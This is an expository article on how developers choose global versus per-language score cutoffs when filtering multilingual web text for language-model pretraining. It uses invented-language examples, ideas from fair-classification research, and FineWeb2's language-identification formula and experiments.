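# Per-language and global cutoffs in filters for multilingual pretraining data

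## What a cutoff does in a multilingual data filter

Developers first train a large language model on raw text, a phase called pretraining. Most of the text comes from the web, much of it from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly releases snapshots of web pages. The snapshots contain news reports and essays, but also menus, spam, keyword lists and bad machine translation, so developers filter them. For a multilingual model, they have to filter text in dozens or hundreds of languages, many of which nobody on the team can read.

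Most filters use a program to give each document a numerical score for some property, such as how confidently the program recognises the language, how often words repeat, or how educational the text looks. The developers then choose a cutoff (many papers call it a threshold), the score at which the filter starts to keep or discard documents. The retention rate is the share of a language's documents that the filter keeps.

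If s(d) is the score of document d and t(L) is the cutoff in language L, the filter keeps d when s(d) ≥ t(L). Where a high score is bad, as with toxicity, the inequality is reversed. A global cutoff makes t(L) the same number in every language, and per-language cutoffs let it vary. Developers can fix either the cutoff or the retention rate, and the other follows from the data. The two choices are equivalent for one language, but across a hundred languages a single cutoff usually produces different retention rates.

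Many languages have more than one writing system, so *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) sorts web text by language and script rather than by language alone. For example, arb_Arab is Standard Arabic in Arabic script, and arb_Latn is Standard Arabic in Latin script. The dataset has 1,868 such language-script pairs, and each can have its own cutoffs.

### One page on its way through the pipeline

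An Arabic blog post about repairing a water pump might be written in a hurry, with hardly any full stops. A crawler saves it as HTML, along with the menu, cookie notice and adverts around it.

Text extraction removes all that. In *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) report that their extracted text took up 62 terabytes, 75 times less than the original crawls.

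The next step is language identification. A small, fast classifier looks at short sequences of characters and returns the most likely language with a confidence score between 0 and 1. It might label the pump post arb_Arab with a score of 0.93. Scraps of text get lower scores. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a report on a machine translation project, shows what a low cutoff lets in with the price line "Internet Plus € 58,50", which the classifier labelled English with a score of 0.19. If the classifier has no label for a language, pages in that language either drop out or get another language's label.

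Most pipelines remove duplicates next, though some do so earlier. The usual method, MinHash, estimates how many short word sequences two documents share. Burchell and colleagues set the similarity cutoff at 0.8 and kept one document from each cluster of near-copies. The order of the stages can affect small languages. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) removed repeated paragraphs before identifying languages, because many pages in other languages carry English cookie warnings. When those warnings were left in, the classifier labelled many pages in low-resource languages (those with little text online) as English or found no clear language.

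Rule-based filters then count features such as words and characters. Burchell and colleagues discarded documents under 500 characters, and documents that averaged fewer than five words per segment, or fewer than ten characters per segment for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The pump post is most at risk from rules about punctuation. C4, an English corpus from Google, dropped every line that did not end in an English punctuation mark. In *mT5*, Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020) built a multilingual version without this rule, since many languages don't use those marks, and required three lines of at least 200 characters instead. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) accepts Arabic pages with no closing punctuation, because informal Arabic on the web often has none, but uses stricter filters for Latin-script languages.

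A quality classifier is a model that learns from examples what its developers count as good text, so what it measures depends on those examples. FineWeb-Edu's English classifier learned from a language model's ratings of educational value, on a scale from 0 to 5. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, instead trained a classifier for each language to distinguish exam questions, instructions and assistant conversations from random web pages. They used up to 80,000 examples of the former and as many random pages. Their score measures how closely a document resembles the chosen examples, and the version they found best uses only the document's first 512 tokens (word pieces). Neither their score nor FineWeb-Edu's measures whether a document is correct or well written.

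A value filter can work in almost the same way as Messmer and colleagues' best classifier. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss open model, describes a toxicity filter that puts a small network on top of the same text representations, but its labels cover bias about race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion or ability, as well as violence and abuse. Its score therefore measures how closely a document resembles text that somebody labelled harmful. The developers discarded the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each of nine languages. Arabic is not one of them, so the pump post would skip this stage. Cruder value filters look for particular words. Xue and colleagues removed pages that contained any entry from a list of bad words, and *BLOOM* (2022) cites a case in which a block list against pornography also suppressed LGBTQ+ text and text in African American English.

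The retention rates of successive filters multiply. If language identification keeps 80% of the pages labelled Arabic, the rules keep half of those, and the quality classifier keeps a tenth of what remains, then 4% of the pages labelled Arabic pass all three filters.

In the last stage, mixing, developers decide how often to sample each language during training. Xue and colleagues sampled language L with probability proportional to |L|^α, where |L| is the number of examples in that language and α was 0.3. A language with 100 times as many examples as another is then sampled only about four times as often. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still uses this exponent, which brings English down to 5.68% of a mixture of 200 languages. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) writes the exponent as 1/τ and calls τ the temperature, but the formula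 is otherwise the same.

Mixing can give a small language more weight, but it cannot restore documents that an earlier filter removed, and Xue and colleagues warn that repeating the same few documents risks overfitting. The Apertus developers instead kept languages at their natural frequency. They had quality filters for only 20 languages besides English, and these kept the best 33% of documents in the early stages of training and the best 10% in the later ones. To keep the proportions between languages steady, the developers cut the remaining languages, more than a thousand of them, to a random 33% and then a random 10%.

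### Five ways to choose the number

Developers have set cutoffs in roughly five ways:

1. Use one score for all languages.
2. Keep the same percentage of documents in each language.
3. Put each language's own statistics into a common formula.
4. Have people who know the language tune the value by hand.
5. Start from the number of tokens needed and work back.

Early filters usually applied one cutoff to every language, especially in language identification. Penedo and colleagues cite mC4, built by Xue and colleagues, which kept only documents with a language confidence above 70%, and CC-100, produced with the CCNet pipeline, which used 50%. A single cutoff requires no knowledge of any particular language. However, according to Penedo and colleagues, confidence runs lower for languages with a close relative, so the same cutoff is stricter for them. By 2022, *No Language Left Behind* was using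 two cutoffs, 0.5 by default and 0.9 for high-resource languages.

Some filters still use the same cutoff for every language. Burchell and colleagues required a language probability of at least 0.5 for every language, and a score of at least 5 on a rule-based measure of document quality. For the next release of the same dataset, *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) describe that measure as language-agnostic and sort the documents of every language into the same levels, from 5 to 10.

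Wenzek and colleagues used a single cutoff of 0.5 for language identification but set separate quality cutoffs for each language. To measure quality, they trained a small language model on each of 48 Wikipedias and computed each page's perplexity, which is low when the page resembles the Wikipedia text and high when it doesn't. The perplexity distributions varied widely between languages. Wenzek and colleagues suspected that this had more to do with the size of the Wikipedias than the quality of the pages, since the English model had about 45 times as much training text as the Gujarati one. They therefore chose cutoffs that divided each language's documents into three equal parts. The pipeline behind CC-100 thus had a global cutoff at one stage and per-language cutoffs at the next, so these terms describe the stages of a pipeline better than the whole.

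Penedo and colleagues replace the single score with a common formula that computes each language's cutoff from its own score distribution. The method can cover more than a thousand languages because nobody has to read a language to set its cutoff.

Cutoffs can also be tuned by hand. For the web-crawl part of the corpus behind BLOOM, an open multilingual model, native speakers set the cutoffs with a tool that showed them the effect of each choice. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports that, across 13 languages, the share of documents the filters removed ranged from 5.2% in Basque to 48.8% in Bengali. The Bengali pages may have been that much worse, or the Bengali speakers may have been stricter, and the percentages alone don't show which. Personal taste can matter a great deal. When Oepen and colleagues asked speakers to mark unnatural text in samples of their data, one Czech annotator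 marked 34% of the documents and another marked 1%. Hand tuning also requires volunteers for each language, and the BigScience project took web-crawl text only in languages for which native speakers had supplied the cutoffs.

A cutoff can be chosen to yield the number of tokens a training run needs. Messmer and colleagues wanted about 70 billion tokens in each language for their main comparison, so they kept 10% of the documents in Chinese, German and French, but 56% in Arabic and 65% in Danish. An Arabic page therefore only has to rank in the top 56%, while a German page on the same subject has to rank in the top 10%. The percentages differ because there is less Arabic text to choose from, not because of the quality of either web. The calculation also assumes that tokens are spread evenly across documents, which is only roughly true. *No Language Left Behind* used similar reasoning to choose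 a cutoff of 0.9 for large languages, which had text to spare.

### Why "the top 10%" is not a global cutoff

A filter that keeps the top 10% of documents in every language compares each document's score with the 90th percentile of scores in that document's language. This cutoff usually differs between languages, even though the share kept is the same.

*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) applies one classifier, which scores pages from 0 to 5, to more than 100 languages and keeps the top 10% in each. It also finds that absolute scores are lower in languages that were missing from the classifier's training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the top 10% begins at 3.0 in German and at 1.8 in Basque. The filter then keeps a Basque page that scores 2.0 and drops a German page that scores 2.9. This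 is sensible if the classifier underrates Basque (a score offset), but rather lenient toward Basque if its pages are in fact worse.

A global cutoff of 3.0 would apply the same score threshold to every language but keep a different share of each language's data. The equal-share rule sounds global because it keeps the same share of every language, but it belongs with the per-language cutoffs because its score threshold varies by language. The word "global" is also confusing in Penedo and colleagues' description of removing duplicates "globally per language", meaning across all the crawl snapshots but within one language at a time.

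### How much text, and what kind

The cutoff determines how much text each language has left. A strict filter on German still leaves billions of tokens. But in FineWeb2, only 474 of the 1,868 language-script pairs have more than a thousand documents, so a filter that keeps a tenth of the documents in each pair would leave the other 1,394 with at most a hundred each. Messmer and colleagues stopped at 20 languages because the number of documents falls quickly beyond them, and filtering for quality would leave too little text to train on.

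The cutoff also determines what kind of text the filter removes. Wenzek and colleagues found valid writing in the worst-scoring third of their documents, such as blog comments in a spoken style and specialist forums full of jargon. These scored badly because their vocabulary was so unlike Wikipedia's, and the pump post could easily be among them. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that value filters can also mistake dialect markers, local idioms and reclaimed slurs for abuse, and so remove too much text in minority varieties.

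Text in many of the smaller languages has little variety to begin with. In 70% of the language-script pairs in FineWeb2, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Penedo and colleagues attribute this to how little other text exists online, and to language classifiers whose training data for many of these languages was Bible text. A strict cutoff that favours encyclopedic prose could well remove the few blogs and forums that are there.

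## What each rule does when scores differ between languages

When a filter keeps a smaller share of one language than of another, either the pages differ or the scorer rates similar pages differently. Three invented languages show why this matters for the choice of cutoff. In language A, a quality classifier's scores are correct and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Language B has the same content as A, but the classifier rates every page 0.5 too low. In language C, the scores are correct, but the pages have less of the trait the classifier measures, with a true mean of −0.5.

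B has a score offset, while C has a real difference. B lacks what researchers who design tests and questionnaires call measurement invariance. *Measurement invariance across chronic conditions*, a study of a health questionnaire, defines the term to mean that people with the same level of a trait should get the same result whichever group they belong to. When they don't, selecting people by a cutoff may be biased.

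### A global cutoff

A global cutoff of 1.28 keeps the top 10% of pages in A. In B and C, a page has to score 1.78 standard deviations above its language's average to pass, and only about 3.8% do. For C, this is what a single standard should produce, because the filter treats each page the same as an equally good page in A. But in B, a page needs a true quality of 1.78 to score 1.28, so the filter loses more than 60% of the pages it would have kept if they had been written in A.

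A stricter cutoff increases the relative loss from the same offset. At a cutoff of 0, the filter keeps 50% of A and 31% of B and C, a ratio of 1.6. At 2.33, it keeps 1% of A and about 0.23% of B and C. The ratio rises to 2.7 at 1.28 and more than 4 at 2.33, even though the gap in percentage points shrinks.

This happens because the normal curve falls away faster the further out one goes. If A and B have equally many pages, there are e^(0.5t + 0.125) A pages for every B page at a score of t. This ratio is 2.1 at a score of 1.28 and 3.6 at 2.33. A cutoff far out in the tail therefore keeps only the scores where B is rarest relative to A.

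Real scores may not follow a normal curve. If the tail were exponential, the ratio would be the same at every cutoff. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) describes scores that cluster near zero with a flatter tail above, so developers would have to measure the effect on their own data. The effect can be large. When Turki and colleagues applied a classifier for Nordic languages to French, the top tenth of pages began at a score of 0.027 out of 1.

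### The equal-share rule

Keeping the top 10% of each language puts the cutoff at 1.28 in A and at 0.78 in B and C. In B, a page that scores 0.78 has a true quality of 1.28, so the filter keeps exactly the same pages it would keep if the scores were correct.

In C, a score of 0.78 means a quality of 0.78. The filter now keeps pages in C with a quality between 0.78 and 1.28, although it rejects equally good pages in A. Pages in this quality range make up about 62% of what the filter keeps in C. If the rule keeps the top 1% instead, the proportion rises to about 77%.

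Both rules keep the highest-scoring pages in each language, and a constant offset in a language's scores doesn't change the order of its pages. The rules differ only in how many pages they keep from each language.

### Why the scores cannot settle it

B and C have identical score distributions, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so any histogram, percentile or retention rate that a developer computes from the scores will be the same for both. But holding them to A's standard requires a cutoff of 0.78 for B and 1.28 for C.

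If a language's true mean is m and the classifier underrates it by d, the observed mean is m − d. An observed mean of −0.5 fits both B, where m = 0 and d = 0.5, and C, where m = −0.5 and d = 0. It also fits a language whose pages are better than A's, with m = 0.25 and d = 0.75. Scoring another billion pages would give a more precise observed mean, but it wouldn't separate m from d.

A developer who uses a global cutoff in effect assumes that d is 0, while one who uses the equal-share rule assumes that the languages have the same distribution of true quality. Either assumption may be reasonable for a particular pair of languages, but the developer needs evidence other than the scores to support it.

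### Matched sets and speakers' labels

A matched set can distinguish B from C because it holds the content fixed. The developers take documents with equivalent versions in A and the other language, score both versions of each, and average the differences. The average would be about 0.5 for B and about 0 for C.

The set doesn't have to be large. If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, then 100 pairs give the average difference with a standard error of 0.06. An error of that size in B's cutoff would change a retention rate of 1% to between 0.84% and 1.16%, which is small compared with the drop to 0.23% without correction.

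*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) applies this method to language models that grade text. On matched content in 23 languages, the grades shifted with the language, and different models shifted in similar ways. The shifts were easy to miss in the usual tests, where a model chooses the better of two answers, because a model can choose well in every language and still give higher grades in one. A fixed cutoff then treats the languages very differently.

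Agreement between models also limits what developers can learn without matched texts or human labels. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a label-free correction based on several models' scores across languages. This could well expose a model whose scores in one language differ from the others'. But if all the models underrate B by the same amount, comparing their scores cannot distinguish B from C.

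The other useful evidence is labels from people who read the language. *Rank Reversal* cites Hada and colleagues, who compared automatic graders with 20,000 judgments by native speakers and found that the uncorrected graders scored too high.

Labels are most useful close to the cutoff. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity* (DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) estimates the rate of good outcomes at each score by averaging over cases with similar scores, then chooses a cutoff for each group so that the rates at the cutoffs match. For the invented languages, suppose speakers of A call 60% of pages with scores near 1.28 good. The developers would look for the scores at which speakers of B and C also call 60% of pages good, and find them near 0.78 in B and 1.28 in C.

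Labelling a random sample of everything the filter keeps is a poorer test. Under the global cutoff, the average quality of kept pages is 1.75 in A and 1.68 in C, even though the standard is identical, because fewer of C's pages lie far above it. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call this the problem of infra-marginality, where averages over everyone selected depend on the shape of each group's distribution as well as on the cutoff.

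Wrongly rejected items are easier to identify in data filtering than in the lending and medical decisions in this literature, because discarded web pages still exist and speakers of the language can read them. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so DiCiccio and colleagues have to extrapolate below the cutoff or lower it for a while.

Labels can carry an offset between languages too, because speakers differ in strictness, as Oepen and colleagues' Czech annotators did. Bilingual annotators who label both languages would reduce this risk. Pages from the same website also resemble each other. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated two groups with 50,000 records each and added 10,000 records from ten new individuals to one of them. A test that treated the records as independent then gave the opposite result about which group had the advantage. In a language where a few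 Bible sites supply most of the text, a thousand labelled pages might amount to a handful of independent observations.

### Correcting the cutoff

Developers who know a language's offset can correct its cutoff. If the classifier scores pages in that language d too low, a page of true quality q gets the score s = q − d. The filter should keep pages with q ≥ t, which means s ≥ t − d. The corrected cutoff is therefore t − d, or t + d if the classifier scores the language's pages d too high.

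| Language | Global cutoff | Equal-share rule | Corrected cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.28, keeps 10% | 1.28, keeps 10% | 1.28, keeps 10% |
| B (rated 0.5 too low) | 1.28, keeps 3.8% | 0.78, keeps 10% | 0.78, keeps 10% |
| C (really 0.5 lower) | 1.28, keeps 3.8% | 0.78, keeps 10% | 1.28, keeps 3.8% |

Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example of an offset this steady from COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely defendants in American courts are to reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, and the two-point gap persists across the range of scores. To apply the same standard of risk to both, a court would set the cutoff for women two points higher.

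For text, the gains from calibrating scores by language can be modest. In *XQ-MEval* (2026), automatic translation metrics scored German and Russian translations differently even when human annotators had judged them comparable in quality. Calibration raised the scores' correlation with human rankings of translation systems only from 45.05 to 46.81 on a scale of 100.

Subtracting one number per language fails when the offset varies by topic. Suppose the classifier rates news in B 0.1 too low and recipes 0.9 too low, for an average of 0.5. At the corrected cutoff of 0.78, a news page needs a true quality of 0.88 to get in, and a recipe needs 1.68. The filter may keep roughly the right number of pages but too much news and too few recipes. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, 18.8% of the variance that remained after centring the scores came from particular items scoring higher or lower in particular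 languages, which no single correction per language can remove.

The offset can also vary with the score. Suppose the classifier compresses B's scores as well as lowering them, so that s = 0.8q − 0.5. The average offset is still 0.5, but a page with a quality of 1.28 scores 0.52. A corrected cutoff of 0.78 would keep only pages with a quality of at least 1.6, which make up 5.5% of B instead of 10%. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* also found that the spread of scores differs between languages, so developers should check the offset near their planned cutoff, not only the average offset.

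Most matched sets consist of translations, and translating a text can change its score. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that language-model judges favour machine-translated text. With GPT-4o as the judge, the bias was minimal in high-resource languages and much stronger in low-resource ones. If translation into B adds 0.2 to a page's score, the matched set shows an offset of 0.3 instead of 0.5. The developers then set the cutoff at 0.98 and keep 6.9% of B. The same bonus in C would make the classifier appear to overrate C, and the resulting cutoff of 1.48 would keep 2.4%.

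If the bias is small in high-resource languages, translating original B pages into A should help, because the scores that matter most then come from text that people wrote in B. Translation errors could still lower A's scores, so it is still useful to check them against a sample of speakers' labels.

### The same offset in a harm filter

A harm filter removes the pages with the highest scores, so a language that is scored too high loses too many pages rather than too few. A cutoff of 2.05 removes 2% of A. In a language that the scorer rates 0.5 too high, the same cutoff removes about 6%, and two thirds of those pages are no more harmful than pages that stay in A. The corrected cutoff is 2.55. If the scorer misses abuse and rates a language 0.5 too low, the filter removes only about 0.5%, and the corrected cutoff is 1.55.

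The ambiguity between B and C also applies here. A language that really has more harmful text, with a mean 0.5 higher than A's, also loses 6% of its pages at a cutoff of 2.05, but in this case the filter is working as its developers intended. Removing the top 2% of every language would keep about 4% of that language's pages that would have been removed if they were in A. The equal-share rule in the Apertus toxicity filter guards against offsets, but it applies the same standard to all languages only if they contain similar amounts of toxic text.

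### The case for one cutoff from fair classification

Courts and banks also apply cutoffs to groups whose scores differ, and research on fair classification offers a general argument for a single cutoff. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) consider judges who must detain or release defendants before trial. Let p be the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the cost of detaining someone, measured in crimes prevented. The expected benefit of detaining a defendant is p − c, so the total benefit is greatest when judges detain everyone with p ≥ c, whatever their group.

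For a data filter, p can stand for the probability that a page is useful in training, and c for the lowest probability that justifies the space the page takes up. The best corpus contains every page with p ≥ c, in any language. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that a single cutoff is also best when the number of people to select is fixed in advance, much as a token budget fixes the size of a corpus.

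Under the equal-share rule, the filter keeps a C page with a quality of 0.8 and drops an A page with a quality of 1.2. Swapping them keeps the corpus the same size and raises its average quality. More such swaps are possible until A and C have the same cutoff.

In this literature, the equal-share rule is called statistical parity or demographic parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that it allows a lender to accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as the percentages accepted match. They add that this can easily happen when one group has little training data, as small languages usually do. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) restates a related result, that the best cutoff depends on the chance of a good outcome at each score and on the costs of errors, but not on how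 many members of a group have each score. The equal-share rule sets each group's cutoff from those counts alone.

Requiring equal acceptance rates can reduce a lender's profit much more than using one cutoff for everybody. Hardt and colleagues compared the two rules on 301,536 American credit scores, using as a benchmark the profit from the most profitable separate cutoffs for each racial group. One cutoff for everybody achieved 99.3% of that profit, and equal acceptance rates achieved 69.8%. But a single cutoff can select groups at very different rates. In the Broward County data, detaining the riskiest 30% of defendants meant detaining 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants.

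### When the argument gives a different answer

The argument for one cutoff assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that pages with the same score are equally likely to be good in every language. This assumption fails in language B, where a cutoff of 1.28 works like a cutoff of 1.78. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues in general that using miscalibrated scores is equivalent to using the wrong cutoffs. DiCiccio and colleagues point out that setting a separate cutoff for each group is equivalent to calibrating the scores and then applying one cutoff to all. So the argument supports the lower cutoff of 0.78 in B, which is the same standard as 1.28 on a different scale.

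Random error in the scores makes "the same standard" harder to define. Suppose error accounts for a fifth of the variance within each language. A page in language A with a score of 1.28 then has an expected quality of 1.02, because some pages score high by luck. A page in language C with the same score has an expected quality of 0.92, because C's average is lower. To make the expected qualities equal at the cutoff, the developers would have to raise C's cutoff to about 1.4, or to 1.78 if error made up half the variance.

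A matched set would show no offset in C, and so no reason to require a higher score from a C page than from its exact translation in A. *Values in Psychometrics* describes the same conflict between two definitions of fairness in testing. The first requires that equally able people get equal scores, and the second requires that equal scores predict equal success. For filtering, the first seems preferable, because the second penalises a page for the low quality of other pages in its language, and the penalty is largest where the scorer is least reliable.

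A classifier can also be calibrated in a language where it barely distinguishes good pages from bad ones. Suppose a fifth of the pages in some language are good, and the classifier gives every page a probability of 0.2. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but a cutoff of 0.3 discards every page, including the good fifth. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use a similar example to show how a decision maker could discriminate by ignoring information about one group. The equal-share rule would keep some of the pages, but it would pick them more or less at random.

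Hardt and colleagues propose a different rule, equal opportunity, which accepts the same share of the qualified people in each group. A filter using this rule might keep 80% of the pages that each language's speakers call good. In languages where the classifier is poor, the cutoff would have to drop to reach that share, and more bad pages would get in. Those pages would end up in the developers' own training data, which gives them a reason to improve the classifier. In the credit data, equal opportunity achieved 92.8% of the maximum profit, far more than equal acceptance rates did.

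The argument for one cutoff also depends on errors being equally harmful in every language. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive the cutoff from the harms and benefits of each decision. In a simple version for filtering, keeping a bad page does harm k and losing a good page does harm l, so the filter should keep a page if its probability p of being good is at least k/(k + l). If the two harms are equal, the cutoff is 0.5. If losing a good page is three times as harmful in a small language, because there are few others to replace it, the cutoff there falls to 0.25, even with perfectly calibrated scores.

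The value of a page may also depend on what else is in the corpus. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is poorly suited to decisions such as university admissions, which often aim to choose the best group and not just the best individuals. Selecting pretraining data seems similar. The ten-millionth German page probably improves a model less than the thousandth page in a language it has barely learned, even if the German page is better written.

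If C has only 10,000 pages, a global cutoff of 1.28 keeps about 380 of them and the equal-share rule keeps 1,000. The extra 620 may be worth keeping because C has so little text, even though their low scores are accurate. An equal share is only one way to keep more of C's pages, and the shortage of text doesn't by itself justify choosing 10%.

Turki and colleagues provide some evidence on this trade-off from Arabic. A model trained on the top 56% of Arabic pages, as ranked by their multilingual classifier, averaged 37.6% on a set of benchmarks. A model trained on the top 10%, repeated ten times to make up the volume, averaged 37.0%, and one trained on the top 20%, repeated five times, averaged 37.1%. These differences of 0.5 to 0.6 points are small, since changing the random seed for the classifier's training sample moved the Arabic average by 0.3 points. But they suggest that keeping more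 text works better than repeating a smaller, higher-scoring portion.

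## Setting cutoffs for language identification and rule-based filters

Penedo and colleagues had no matched sets to guide FineWeb2's cutoffs. Instead, they trained small language models on the pages that different cutoffs kept and compared the models on benchmarks. This tests how useful the pages are for training, which a score can only estimate, but it requires a new model for every cutoff in every language. They did this for nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. For the other thousand or so languages, they set cutoffs using the formulas that had worked in those nine.

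Penedo and colleagues trained each 1.46-billion-parameter model on a single language, so data in one language couldn't affect scores in another. They kept 84 of 197 benchmark tasks, on which small models improve steadily and beat random guessing, and rescaled the scores so that random guessing scores 0%. Most scores in the cutoff experiments are between 5% and 16%, since the models trained on only about 30 billion tokens.

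### The classifier and its confidence

The English dataset FineWeb kept the roughly 40% of pages with an English score of at least 0.65, and its multilingual successor, FineWeb2, starts with the other 60%. *FLUX* (2026), which describes an English corpus, uses the same cutoff and sets the remaining pages aside for multilingual use. Messy English pages with low scores therefore end up in the multilingual pool, where another classifier has to sort them.

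FineWeb2 identifies languages with GlotLID, which has labels for 1,880 languages, while the classifier used for CC-100 has labels for 176. GlotLID also has labels for unknown scripts and for junk such as wrongly decoded text and broken PDFs. Penedo and colleagues compared the two classifiers by training models on the pages each one selected, with no confidence cutoff. The models trained on GlotLID's pages were better in higher-resource languages and slightly worse in lower-resource ones, but the team chose GlotLID for its coverage.

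Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to how well language identification classifiers work on web text. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label lines of web text in 109 languages, then tested eight classifiers on these lines and on five common test sets. No classifier did well on every kind of text, and the common test sets overestimated accuracy on web pages for many languages. The new benchmark may also be too easy, because the team used existing classifiers to find pages to label and so missed any text that all those classifiers overlook.

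*Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (2024) found that documents with low language-identification confidence scores mostly fall into four types: pages in several languages, pages full of stray characters from a failed conversion, pages in a language closely related to another, and pages in low-resource languages that the classifier misidentified. There is good reason to discard pages of the first two types, but low scores on the other two are a reason to distrust the classifier.

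A high confidence score doesn't guarantee that a page is mostly in the identified language. *Mangosteen* (2025), which describes a Thai corpus, found that the fastText classifier was often close to 100% confident that a page was Thai when at most 40% of its characters were, so no confidence cutoff would remove such pages.

### The formula for language confidence

Penedo and colleagues set each language's cutoff one standard deviation below the median confidence of the pages with that label, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9:

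t(L) = max{0.3, min{0.9, median − σ}}

In Hindi, the median score is 0.862 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the cutoff is 0.68. If GlotLID scored every Hindi page 0.1 lower, the median and the cutoff would both drop by 0.1 and the same pages would pass. The formula therefore corrects for a constant score offset, as long as the cutoff stays between the formula's two limits.

Junk also lowers the cutoff. If many pages in other languages get the Hindi label with low confidence, they pull the median down and usually widen the spread, so the cutoff becomes more lenient when it should be stricter. Low scores can again reflect either a real difference or a score offset, and the formula treats them all as an offset until the cutoff reaches its floor of 0.3.

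To check the formula, Penedo and colleagues trained models at cutoffs that removed 5% of the data, 10%, 15% and so on, and at some round cutoffs such as 0.7 and 0.9.

| Language | Formula's cutoff | Share it removes | Best-scoring cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.88 | about 5% | 0.883 to 0.9 |
| Chinese | 0.74 | 15–20% | 0.895 to 0.937 |
| French | 0.82 | 12–15% | 0.750 to 0.932 |
| Hindi | 0.68 | 20–25% | 0.483 to 0.557 |
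| Russian | 0.90 | 3–5% | 0.8 and above |
| Swahili | 0.30 | 64.2% | 0.186 to 0.544 |
| Telugu | 0.70 | about 25% | 0.701 |
| Thai | 0.90 | 3.5% | 0.9 to 0.961 |
| Turkish | 0.88 | 10–14% | 0.866 and above |

Penedo and colleagues report that the formula gives a cutoff in the best-scoring range for seven of the nine languages. The cutoff is too low for Chinese and too high for Hindi.

A cutoff of 0.9 removes at most 5% of the Russian pages, while a cutoff of 0.3 removes almost two thirds of the Swahili pages. The median score for pages labelled Swahili is 0.186, so one standard deviation below the median is far under 0.3, and Swahili's cutoff is the floor of 0.3. Without the floor, the filter would have kept more than half of the Swahili pages.

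In Penedo and colleagues' results for Swahili, the model trained with a cutoff of 0.544 scored 11.6%, against 10.9% at 0.3 and 8.8% with no cutoff, although they say that a cutoff around 0.3 performs best. The 0.544 cutoff removed 70% of the pages. A gain of 2.8 points from discarding so much text suggests that most pages labeled Swahili were of little use, and that GlotLID wasn't just giving low scores to good Swahili.

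Most of the other differences are much smaller. In Turkish, raising the cutoff from 0.724 to 0.750 removed another 0.5% of the data, and the score rose from 9.3% to 10.2%. In Arabic, removing another 0.4% raised the score from 15.4% to 16.1%. Removing so few pages is unlikely to change scores that much, so gaps of under a point are probably mostly noise. The formula's two misses are of this size. The best Chinese models scored 15.1%, and those nearest the formula's cutoff scored 14.4% and 14.8%. In Hindi, the best score was 9.8%, and the scores nearest the formula's cutoff were 9.3% and 9.5%. But noise could also explain some of the seven hits. In Thai, the model with no cutoff scored 6.8%, the same as the one with a cutoff of 0.9.

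Judging roughly from these results, a global cutoff of about 0.9 would have done about as well as the formula or better in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian, Thai and Turkish. It would have done badly in Hindi, because a cutoff of 0.862 already removed half the data and gave the lowest score of all eleven Hindi models, 8.7%. In Swahili it would have left less than 30% of the pages, with unknown results. So the case for adapting this cutoff to each language depends on a few languages where confidence is low or widely spread. Most languages in FineWeb2 have even less text than Swahili, so the same may well be true of them, but Swahili and Telugu are the only low-resource languages in the experiment.

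### Five ways to adapt an English rule

After identifying languages and removing duplicates, FineWeb2 applies three groups of rules. The FineWeb quality rules limit the share of lines that don't end in punctuation and the number of lines per word. The Gopher quality rules, named after a DeepMind language model, limit the average word length and the share of words that contain no letters. The Gopher repetition rules limit duplicate lines and repeated sequences of words.

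English cutoffs for rule-based filters can be badly wrong for other languages. *FLUX* gives the usual English limits on average word length as 3 and 10 characters. Most Chinese words have one or two characters, so a minimum of 3 would reject nearly every Chinese page. German has long compound words, so its pages are more likely to exceed the maximum than to fall below the minimum.

Penedo and colleagues compared five methods of choosing the values. To see how they differ, take the maximum of 10, and suppose that word length averages 5 characters on English pages and 6 on German ones, with standard deviations of 1.25 and 1.4. (These averages are invented.)

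- **English** keeps the limit of 10.
- **MeanStd** keeps the distance from the mean. In English, 10 is four standard deviations above the mean, so the German limit is 6 + 4 × 1.4 = 11.6.
- **MedianRatio** scales the limit by the ratio of the medians. If these are also 5 and 6, the German limit is 12.
- **Quantile** keeps the share removed. If 10 removes 0.5% of English pages, the German limit is the value that removes 0.5% of German pages.
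- **10Tail** uses the value that removes exactly 10% of German pages.

They calculated the last four on two kinds of reference text, ordinary web pages and Wikipedia. (Languages without a Wikipedia used GlotLID's training corpus.)

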